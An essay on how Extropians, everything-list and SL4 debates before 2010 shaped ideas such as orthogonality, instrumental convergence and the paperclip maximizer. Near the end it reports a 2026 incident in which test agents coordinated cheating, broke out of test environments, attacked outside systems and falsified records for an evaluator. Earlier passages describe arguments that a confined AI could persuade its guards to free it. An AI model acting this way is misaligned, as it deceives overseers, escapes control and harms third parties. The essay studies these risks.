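# How email lists before 2010 shaped ideas about AI risk and digital minds

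## The email lists, their members and the ideas they inherited

Between the early 1990s and 2009, a few hundred people argued by email about machines more intelligent than any human, copying human minds into computers, and how people ought to treat minds that run on computers. They argued mostly on three mailing lists, the Extropians list, the everything-list and SL4. Several of them later founded or worked at research institutes, and academics now write papers on the questions they had debated in their spare time.

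People disagree about how much of this began on the lists. A speaker in *The AI Doomers*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces all present talk of AI risk to a "weird, offshoot, 1980s group of futurists called the Extropians". Maxwell Tabarrok read through the old messages for *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023) and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern debate had already taken place by 1996. Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), traced the main arguments about dangerous AI back to 1863 in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, through essays, lectures and novels. Tabarrok and Muehlhauser can both be right, since the debate on the lists in 1996 may have started long before.

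### How an email list worked

An email list has a single address and a group of subscribers. When a subscriber writes to the address, a program sends a copy to every subscriber, and replies go to everyone too. A reply keeps the earlier message's subject line, with "Re:" in front, and archiving software groups messages with the same subject into a thread. When the topic changed, a careful writer gave the message a new subject and kept the old one in brackets. Den Otter (1998) did this in *Singularity mailing list (Was: Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams)*, when a thread about the Singularity, the expected arrival of intelligence greater than human, turned into a discussion of a new list devoted to it.

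Most writers quoted the message they were answering. The mail program copied it with a ">" at the start of each line, and the writer deleted the irrelevant parts and typed a reply under each remaining passage. In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted ten mock commandments for people who spread ideas about the future. One advised giving an audience enough future shock to feel, but not so much that it ran away screaming. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*, quoted only that commandment and wrote underneath that it took half the fun out of it. In long disputes the quotations nested, so one message might contain fragments from three or four people. Readers of such messages can see each objection next to its answer, but a writer's whole position is often scattered over dozens of them.

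On most lists nobody reviewed a message before it went out. On SL4, for example, Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small software firm, answered a newspaper story about technology and human extinction by recommending the technology his own firm was developing. Other members could only respond to a bad message with a better one or ignore it. The format is useful to historians because each message carries a name or pseudonym, a date and a time, so anyone can establish who made a surviving argument first, often to the minute.

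### The three lists

The Extropians list came out of a small Californian movement. The philosopher Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, ran the magazine *Extropy* from 1988. *The Subculture* dates their Extropy Institute to 1990, when the community was growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred. More used "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. The movement was one form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. lukeprog dates the movement's email list to 1991.

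At first only paying members could join the list, and they could not pass messages on. When he learned that nobody had archived the early years, Yudkowsky (1999, *Re: Nextropians*) compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. A public web archive opened in July 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, whose author built a search tool for the messages, counts roughly 130,000 surviving messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, an average of more than fifty a day. Subjects included cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), nanotechnology, space settlement, free-market politics and artificial intelligence. From 2003 the list continued as extropy-chat, and the two archives together hold about 256,000 messages.

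Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, started the everything-list on 15 January 1998 and advertised it to the Extropians. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) gave its subject as "the idea that all possible universes exist". He asked what the set of all possible universes is, what probability an observer should give to being in one of them rather than another, and why the future looks more random than the past. He suggested three papers as a basis for discussion. In one, Nick Bostrom examined the doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of all human births as evidence about how many humans there will ever be. In the other two, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark discussed the idea that our universe is one of a vast collection, which Schmidhuber described in terms of computer programs and Tegmark in terms of mathematical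 structures. The topic is connected to AI because, if every possible universe exists, many of them contain exact copies of any given person, and some of those copies are inside computers. The members soon had to ask how an observer with many copies should reason.

SL4 grew out of dissatisfaction with the Extropians list. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) praised that list as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock" but reported three standing complaints: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. His first solution was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Its rules excluded philosophy, ethics, morality and the question of whether a given future was desirable. Anyone who wanted to discuss those topics was to use the Extropians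 list instead.

SL4 followed in February 2000 and took its name from the top level of Yudkowsky's Shock Level scale. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a person's place on the scale is the level of future technology they can face with "calm acceptance"; lower levels seem boring to them and higher ones flaky. Unlike the other lists, SL4 had a moderator. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and preferred advanced questions to repeated discussion of the basics. Its archive holds 21,302 messages, about a sixth as many as the older Extropians archive. SL4 did not carry over the ban on ethics. Dai's threads there included "supergoal stability" and "moral symmetry", both from 2002.

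### The people who recur

Max More grew up in Britain, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987. In a 1995 profile in The Observer, More described overcoming limits as the theme that connected science fiction, libertarian politics and life extension. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on early versions of PGP, an email encryption program. CryptoCoinsNews counts Finney among the experts who supplied the Extropians list with technical detail. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University whose long disagreement with Yudkowsky later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Anders Sandberg, from Sweden, trained in computational neuroscience. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

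Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when SL4 began and had recently taken up AI without a university degree. He later co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Robert Bradbury wrote about computers the size of a solar system, built as nested shells around a star. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was chief technology officer of the company Webmind around 2001. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted machines to learn their values from human happiness, and clashed with Yudkowsky over this idea.

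Wei Dai's posts show how closely the lists were connected. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads Dai started on a cryptography list from 1994, the Extropians list from 1997, the everything-list from 1998 and SL4 from 2002. In June 2002 Dai sent the same message on anthropic reasoning (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence as an observer) to both the Extropians list and the everything-list. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told the everything-list that many people at Yudkowsky's institute, which Dai had visited, had been following the list for years. The message also helps explain why this history stops around 2009. By then Dai was spending time mostly on LessWrong, a group blog where readers could vote on posts and follow threaded comments more easily, and other list members were moving there too. Because many of the same people read all three lists,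 it often matters little which one first carried an idea.

### Superintelligence, uploads and substrate independence

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The definition doesn't specify how the intellect comes about, so it could be software or an enhanced human brain.

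An upload is a mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. To make one, someone would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, write a program that computes how each cell responds to the others, and connect the program to a robot body or a simulated world. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the best-known version in *Mind Children* (1988). In his version, a robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the program and the living tissue. Once the patient can't tell which is in use, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the patient is running on the machine.

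Whoever controls the computer can pause an upload, copy it, or run it at a different speed. In the 2010 thread that Dai began, Jason Resch calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through about 2,700 years in one ordinary day. The broader term "digital mind" covers both uploads and minds that programmers build from scratch.

Whether Moravec's patient survives the operation depends on substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of its processes and not on the material that carries them out. An abacus and a silicon chip can both compute the same sum, and on this view different materials can likewise support the same thoughts and feelings. The idea was familiar in academic philosophy by the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam defended a version of it under the name functionalism.

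John Searle made the classic case against substrate independence in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that a computer simulation of a brain need not have a mind, just as a simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Defenders answer that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, because a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Anyone who sides with Searle also has to say at which layer of Moravec's surgery the patient's experience fades, and why the patient goes on reporting that nothing has changed. Searle can reply that the report is only behavior, which the program would produce whether or not the patient still had experiences. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the matter. Much of what list members wrote about the rights of simulated people fails if substrate independence is false.

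### What was already in print

The fear that machines would overtake people dates back to the Victorian era. Samuel Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* (1863) described humans as creating their own successors and proposed, perhaps not quite seriously, destroying every machine before it was too late. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) depicted a robot uprising. Alan Turing treated the idea more soberly in a 1951 lecture, saying that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

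The lists inherited from mathematicians the idea that machines could design ever better machines. In 1949 John von Neumann observed that below a certain level of complexity a machine can build only simpler machines, while above it each can build something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". In 1959 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, applied this idea to intelligence. He argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an explosion would then "clearly occur". In 1965 he called this the "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing its successor, which could design a better machine in turn. Good did not say how long each generation would take to design the next, or how much better the next would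 be. Half a century later, Yudkowsky wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that hardly anyone had yet tried to treat the thesis formally.

Good also saw the problem of control, and wrote in 1959 that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947) had already shown how such an aim might go wrong. Its robots must keep people from harm, so they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of those who resist. In 1970 Good rejected the obvious safeguard, a switch to cut the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and in time replace them with robots. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made a similar case against physical confinement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by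 guards who think a million times more slowly, and argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find some helpful advice to give the guards that would also lead to escape.

Some of the ideas the lists inherited were political. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), two superpowers race to build thinking machines, and one of the machines takes control of the planet. Cade argued the same year that any nation led by such a machine would dominate the rest, and that this would end in "a single supreme central authority". Bostrom later called such a world order a singleton.

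Writers had also begun to consider the inner life of machines. In 1970 Good asked what would follow if machines replaced people and turned out not to be conscious. The result would be a busy but pointless "zombie world". Good gave it a value of zero, which still ranked it above societies in which most people lived in misery. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is the fullest early treatment of uploads. Its uploads, known as Copies, depend on whoever pays for their computing time. The main character has a computer calculate the successive mental states of a Copy of himself in scrambled order, and the Copy notices nothing. He concludes that a mind doesn't need a continuous machine to run it, a view close to the everything-list's idea that all possible worlds are real.

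Most of these passages, though not Egan's, appear in lukeprog's timeline, which sometimes gives the older writers too much credit. It applies the modern terms "convergent instrumental goals" and "treacherous turn" to Thomas Ryan's 1977 thriller *The Adolescence of P-1* because its fictional program gathers resources and fakes its own death. Ryan described one machine behaving this way, which is narrower than the general claim that machines with very different goals would all have reason to do so.

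### Testing a claim of origin

We can ask whether each idea is older than the lists, whether its first record is a list message, and whether members refined it or only spread it. An idea counts as older if an earlier text contains the argument itself, not just a story with a similar plot. The intelligence explosion is older because Good published the argument decades before the Extropians list began.

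An idea counts as refined only if the text shows a sharper definition, a number where there had been none, or an answer to an objection. Members could also test an argument. Before the lists existed, Good and Vinge had both argued that a confined machine could talk its way out. Members of SL4 acted this out over text chat, with one person playing the machine and another its jailer, and reported the results. Members who repeated an argument without changing it only spread it, though that could still have large effects if a reader went on to found an institute.

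"First recorded" is the weakest of the verdicts. It means only that nobody has yet found an earlier text. The sender may have got the idea from a conference, a private letter or a lost message. Lost messages matter most for the early 1990s, because Vinge's essay and Egan's novel both appeared after the Extropians list had started but before its public archive opened. If a subscriber made one of their points first, in 1992 say, the message has probably not survived, and Vinge or Egan gets the credit.

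## Whether a superintelligence would have good values, and the paperclip example

In the winter of 1998–99, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligence would be good. Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics and Yudkowsky was nineteen. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out what was right and do it, but Bostrom thought it might know what was right and still do something else. Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of Bostrom's view, which became a standard premise in the case for worrying about AI.

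The question is much older than the lists. David Hume argued in 1739 that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them.

### Leaving morality to the machine

Yudkowsky argued that people should bring about the Singularity and leave moral questions to the minds that came out of it. "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you," he wrote, so people could only assign probabilities to moral claims. He assumed that sound moral reasoning holds for any mind that can follow it, so a superintelligence would find the good reasons for acting, follow them, and reject bad ones. He also thought that building human moral guesses into such a mind would do harm. He admitted that there would be a serious problem if superintelligent minds ignored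 morality, but saw no way to find out except to try.

On 4 December 1998 Bostrom disputed the first premise. People may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some moral truths, one of those truths may count against hurrying. Bostrom felt pretty sure that it would be right to wait a year if doing so greatly raised the chance that everyone now alive survives the Singularity. He expected Yudkowsky to object that the human wish to survive is an accident of evolution, and he answered that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too but are no less real.

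This doesn't refute the second premise, since someone can know that torture is wrong and still expect a superintelligence to know it better. Bostrom took up that premise in his next message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered on 6 December. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognize good and bad, but thought that whether it would want to act on that knowledge depended on how moral it already was. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences and to tie those drives to a moral system that valued human survival.

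Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He later gave up that conclusion but kept many of his reasons for it. A built-in value might be mistaken, or might conflict with what the machine later worked out, and the machine might then try to remove the source of the conflict. Values also need definitions, and if designers told a machine to preserve humans but defined "human" too rigidly, people might live screaming for billions of years in bodies they could neither leave nor improve. He worried most about the long run, because small errors in the machine's first values would either cancel out or grow as it made itself more intelligent, and nobody could say which.

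He estimated a 1% chance that "AI coercions", his term for built-in values, could make the difference between extermination and paradise. Humans would also be enhancing their own minds, so someone would have to stop them or put the same constraints on them. He divided the chance by another 100 because such constraints would be hard to make last, which left one chance in ten thousand. He gave no basis for the 1% or the factor of 100.

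Bostrom (1998) replied the next day with a more careful version of the plan. He argued that the designers need not foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they meant their moral system to apply. They would have to define a system that placed great value on human survival and give the machine a strong desire to follow it. Asked what would happen if they got it wrong, he answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants democratically overrule the machine's other rules. He also offered Yudkowsky a reason to spare humanity that relied on Yudkowsky's own premises. The universe has enough resources to support a few people who refuse to upload, he argued, and keeping them alive would use little of it while guarding against the possibility that human life turns out to have great moral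 value.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky now each held half of what became the usual argument about AI risk. Bostrom saw that an intelligent system would not necessarily have good motives, but he was fairly unconcerned about the difficulty of specifying them. Yudkowsky saw how badly specifying values in writing could go wrong, but he trusted that greater intelligence would lead to better ones. Anyone who accepts both worries has to conclude that a superintelligence may not have good values by default and that it will be hard to give it them deliberately.

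### Whether an AI needs goals at all

The argument resumed in February 1999 under the subject line "Posthuman mind control". Yudkowsky now set objective morality aside and made five claims that he thought would hold even if morality were subjective:

1. He could write an AI that operated without initial goals, so simplicity favored leaving them out.
2. This was no quirk of one design. An AI's choices follow from its reasoning, and anyone who wants to impose different choices has to supply different reasons.
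3. Any system that can reason abstractly, reason about itself and learn rules of thumb from experience can make choices.
4. Superintelligences probably would not have goal systems, because goals as separate parts of a mind are an accident of how human minds are built.
5. Choices depend on knowledge, so they change as intelligence grows, and "the idea of an absolutely constant goal system is a chimera."

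He supported the second and fourth claims with an account of emotion. He argued that emotions were once the entire mind and still carry their own instincts, intuitions and reflexes. When people get angry at a man, they acquire the goal of hitting him, and their opinion of him also changes. He concluded that someone who pictures emotions as a list of preset goals will imagine that an AI needs such a list too.

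Bostrom answered two days later that anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition, because intelligent behavior means purposeful action, and purposeful action is action toward a goal. He distinguished goals from emotions with the example of a cold but shrewd military commander, who does the job well and feels nothing but still has to know what outcome he is trying to bring about. Bostrom called an agent's ultimate goals its fundamental values.

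The definition is an effective objection to Yudkowsky's first claim. A program that concludes "this is right" needs something to turn that conclusion into action, and Bostrom would call that a goal. The definition is a much weaker objection to his fifth claim. It shows that an agent acting intelligently has some purpose at each moment, but that purpose could change every year, and a superintelligence is predictable only if its purpose lasts.

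### Does religious conversion refute Bostrom?

Bostrom expected goals to last because an agent can only judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. In an invented example, a machine's goal is to make paperclips. It predicts that it will make a million if it keeps this goal and none if it rewrites itself to make staples instead. The first future is better by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. Bostrom concluded that agents do not rationally change their fundamental values, apart from a special case involving a mind scan. They change lesser values all the time, judging each change by their fundamental ones.

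Yudkowsky replied that humans switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. He argued that if Bostrom meant those values were never truly fundamental, then an AI's "make people happy" would not be fundamental either. He listed his own fundamental values in order: first to eat, sleep and survive, then to serve humanity, then to bring about a Singularity, and at present to "do what is right".

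Bostrom gave three answers on 1 March. First, fundamental values can change without anyone rationally choosing the change, as happens at puberty. Second, a value that someone calls fundamental may be only an official policy. If people's professed values were their real ones, everybody would be willing to suffer torment and death for them. Third, people whose values conflict may have to combine them into a weighted sum, which shows that the separate values were not fundamental. He thought "do what is right" was nearly empty, like an instruction to do the best thing to do.

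The next day Yudkowsky asked whether someone who grows up a New Age believer and becomes an agnostic has failed to make a rational choice. He also asked whether "fundamental values" just meant values that do not change. If so, Bostrom's claim was true by definition and predicted nothing.

The agnostic is the easier case for Bostrom, because that person changed a belief about the world. The agnostic may always have wanted to live by the truth, and the new way of life serves that value better. A harder case is someone who lived for money and now lives for God. Judged by money alone, the conversion was a mistake, and the person would have refused it if offered the choice in advance. Bostrom can say that grief or a persuasive friend caused the change, and that the convert did not choose it on the basis of the earlier values. But his second answer weakens his case here, because some converts have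 died for their new religion. By his own test of sacrifice, their new value was fundamental, and it had replaced another.

The counterexample therefore shows only that fundamental values change in humans, which Bostrom had already allowed, and not that an agent with one clear top goal would choose to give it up. Yudkowsky himself later used a thought experiment that makes Bostrom's point, in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people killed.

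Yudkowsky's question about AIs holds up better. He asked why, if humans with conflicting values have to redefine them, the same thing would not happen to one of Bostrom's machines. Bostrom largely conceded this four years later in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that humans have competing drives and perhaps no top goal at all, so the argument for stable goals need not apply to them. He thought it did apply to a superintelligence with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", and he took this as a reason to build one that way, which turned his claim about what intelligent agents do into advice for designers.

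### Yudkowsky changes his mind

On 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky still believed that sufficiently superintelligent minds would reach the same truth whatever ideas they started with. By March 2003, he was describing a hostile AI that cared only about paperclips. Other documents narrow down when he changed his mind. In 2001, he published a long design for Friendly AI, meaning AI whose makers deliberately give it benevolent goals, which is hard to reconcile with leaving morality entirely to the machine. In autobiographical blog posts from 2008, he described a gradual change that began around 2000, when he started working full time on how to put a morality into an AI. By that account, working on the details led him to give up his old belief over several years.

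Yudkowsky gave a different sort of explanation on SL4 in December 2004, in a message about how the questions people ask can distort the answers they get. He wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He considered whether the people who argued with him on the Extropians list had pushed him into the mistake, and decided he would have made it anyway. He blamed his parents and others who had told him repeatedly, when he was younger, that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He had reacted against this cliché, and in 2004 he still thought it was wrong.

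This is one man's memory of his own motives, but it suggests that Bostrom's arguments had little effect at the time. Yudkowsky saw the essential objection in December 1998 and kept disagreeing for months. In both explanations, something other than the list changed his mind.

Yudkowsky's new position was nearly the opposite of his old one. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes a later list of Yudkowsky's claims, which begins with the claims that intelligence can serve any compact goal and that "AIs are not automatically nice". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Yudkowsky still thought that moral statements can be true or false, but he now thought that a powerful machine could pursue something other than what is moral. If a machine with the goal of making paperclips were asked to choose a new goal, he thought, it would use its current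 goal to decide and would choose paperclips again.

### From the emails to the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named his side of the argument the orthogonality thesis and stated it in general form. The thesis is that a mind of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where almost every point is a possible agent. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi.

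Bostrom first set out the core ideas in emails. In December 1998 he distinguished recognizing the good from wanting it, and in February and March 1999 he argued that agents do not rationally change their fundamental values. He reused the second argument in 2012 as "goal-content integrity", an agent's tendency to protect its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

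In the paper, Bostrom defined intelligence, which the emails had not done, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition let him set aside the question of whether some desires are irrational, as some philosophers believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and good planning is enough to make a machine powerful.

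Bostrom responded similarly to moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. He argued that even if such facts exist and anyone who fully understands them is bound to act on them, a machine might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. In 1998 he had granted that any sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to tell good from bad, but by 2012 his argument no longer depended on this.

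Bostrom also accommodated part of Yudkowsky's case from 1999, when Bostrom had defined intelligence as requiring goals. In 2012 he considered a system so alien that it had nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs or desires. He argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold for it too, provided that someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal.

Other additions set limits. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. An agent might rationally change its final goals in four situations: when others can see its goals and will deal with it only if it has certain ones, when others simply care what its goals are, when it has a goal about what its own goals should be, and when part of its goal takes more resources to store than it is worth. The first seems to derive from the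 mind-scan exception. Bostrom also stressed that the thesis concerns what is possible and does not imply that programmers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

The 2012 paper combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival, better technology and more resources. Orthogonality alone implies only that a superintelligence might have a strange goal. Instrumental convergence explains why a strange but harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would benefit from more computers, and it could build them on land where people live.

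The lists refined the idea of orthogonality but did not originate it. Hume had already separated belief from motive, and people have long known that someone can be both clever and bad. Bostrom and Yudkowsky applied the separation to possible future machines, tested it against objections, and argued over what designers should do about it.

### Petersen's objection

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that superintelligences are more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allows, using premises that Bostrom largely accepts. He starts from the difficulty of writing goals down. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count a staple, a clip that is 20 nanometers long and could never hold a sheet of paper, or a clip that exists only in a simulation. Programmers cannot answer every such question beforehand, so a machine with any but the simplest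 goal has to learn what its goal is.

It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard for getting the answer right. If that standard is another goal, then the other goal was the final one, and if there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen's answer is that the machine can seek coherence, looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, with all of its thoughts open to revision. He thinks people do this when they figure out what they really want, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warm cheer over cold cash. On this view, Yudkowsky's "do what is right" is a vague goal rather than an empty one, and reasoning can fill it in.

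Petersen then argues that coherence leads toward ethics. An agent that makes plans has to be able to count on its future selves to carry them out, and Parfit's man can't. In a version by the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman named Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic. She knows she will cancel it in horror when Tuesday comes, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent treats its future selves as partners. But software can copy and split itself, so a superintelligence would find no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. It would also find none between its past selves and the designers who set its goals. The designers wanted paperclips that hold paper, so it would want useful ones. The designers' goals are in turn connected to other people's, and an agent that tries to reconcile everyone's goals with its own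 is doing something very like moral reasoning.

Petersen gave about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He accepted that the argument fails for a machine with a simple enough goal, such as producing as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size.

The best reply to Petersen is that a machine can know what its makers intended without adopting their intentions. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led their ancestors to have children, and they use contraception anyway. Petersen's appeal to vague boundaries between persons does not help his argument much either. He himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Such a Caligula could agree that no deep line separates him from anyone else and still want all of them to suffer. Whether coherence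 makes an agent kind depends on what it wants at the start, as Bostrom held in 1998. Petersen's argument has more force against the idea that programmers write down a complex goal once and the machine simply carries it out.

### Evidence from AI systems in 2026

For most of this history nobody had a machine to test the argument on. In August 2026 Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt investigated an incident during OpenAI's tests of AI agents, on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Some of the hacking tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorized message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Hundreds broke out of their test environments and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents also falsified records of what they had done, because they expected an automated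 evaluator to inspect those records. Cotra remarked afterward that the agents also tried to get generally useful things, such as better internet access, without a specific plan for how these would help them cheat.

Agents that hide how they got a result have presumably recognized that someone would object to their method. The incident therefore supports Bostrom's distinction between recognizing a standard and wanting to follow it. It also fits instrumental convergence, because the agents sought resources that nobody had told them to seek. But it is weak evidence about final goals. The agents seem to have wanted to pass their tests, which is an ordinary aim for a system trained by rewarding success, unlike an arbitrary goal such as counting sand. The Yudkowsky of 1999 could also have said that these agents were not yet intelligent enough for their values to converge on the truth.

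He might have claimed some credit on another point, since engineers do not give a language model its goals by writing a list. They train the model on text and then on feedback about its performance, and afterward try to infer its goals from its behavior. Bostrom's plan to define a moral system and give the machine a strong desire to live by it depended on the machine having a place where designers could put that desire. Current models have no obvious place for it, so their makers can't simply read off the top goal and check it.

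### Who first thought of the paperclips

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligence that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it exactly. It always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, counting each one for as long as it lasts. If the first paperclip lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂, and so on up to the last, the machine tries to make the sum

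U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

as large as possible. People do not appear in the sum. They matter to the machine only if they could stop it, help it, or supply it with atoms.

The first recorded mention of the paperclip example is in Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, in a thread called "who cares if humanity is doomed". He wrote in passing of an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and did not present the image as new. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues* followed at a conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August, and was on his website by 5 August. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI and on whether a confined machine could talk its way out, but credited nobody for the paperclips.

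The interval of less than five months is too short to show who thought of the example first. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference, possibly before March. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that as far as he knew the example was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message of his, which he remembered as describing tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody is known to have found it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been discussing the motives of machines since 1998, so they are unlikely to have chosen paperclips independently. A conversation or a lost message is a more likely explanation.

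The paperclip example caught on quickly. In February 2004 another SL4 member doubted that a mind could hold together if its parts were so far apart that slow communication left them months out of sync. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a problem for a human mind, but wrote that "making lots of paperclips" was a different issue, evidently expecting readers to know what he meant.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already imagined a machine that takes over the world for the sake of a narrow task. According to a 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might seize all the resources of Earth to build bigger computers. The textbook gave no date for the suggestion. Minsky's version already contains the idea that later became instrumental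 convergence, so that part of the paperclip story is older than the messages of 2003. The paperclips add a worthless goal. Mathematicians would at least have wanted Minsky's proof, while hardly anyone wants a planet's worth of paperclips. (The problem is no longer open. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.)

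### Given the wrong goal, or acquired an alien one

People have drawn two lessons from the paperclip example. In the first, programmers give a machine the wrong goal and it pursues that goal too well. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure. In the second, programmers aim for something sensible, but the process that produces the machine leaves it with a goal that nobody chose and that looks random to humans. This is an inner alignment failure. Thinking harder about what to ask for addresses the first problem but would not be enough to fix the second, because a team could ask for exactly the right thing and still get a machine with a different goal.

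Bostrom's 2003 paper supports the first reading. He initially used paperclips as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have. When he returned to them, he explained that a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the machine manages a factory and has been told to maximize output. Most retellings follow this pattern. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun describes a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence" and asks the reader to imagine giving a capable AI a single objective.

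Yudkowsky says he meant the second. In 2018 he explained that he had in mind a complete failure to control a superintelligence's goals. The machine would end up with preferences that seem random from a human point of view, and the most efficient way to satisfy them would happen to be a tiny molecular structure that looks a bit like a paperclip. On this account, nobody asked for paperclips, and the machine doesn't value them as paperclips.

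The surviving evidence for this is thin. The phrase from March 2003 mentions manufacturing paperclips, not molecules, and leaves open how the machine got its goal, so it fits either lesson. The message Yudkowsky remembers would settle the question, but nobody has found it. He may well remember correctly, since he had warned in 1998 that small errors in a machine's values might grow as it improved, and someone with that worry would naturally fear a goal that nobody chose. Even so, readers in 2003 could not have learned the second lesson from the March phrase alone.

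LessWrong wiki editors revised the origin story of the paperclip example as Yudkowsky's account spread. An older entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, states that the idea was "First described by Bostrom (2003)". The edit history shows that an editor changed this to credit conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, and that a later edit credited Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians list. Editors also added a note that the originally intended lesson was inner alignment failure. The note was later revised to say only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this.

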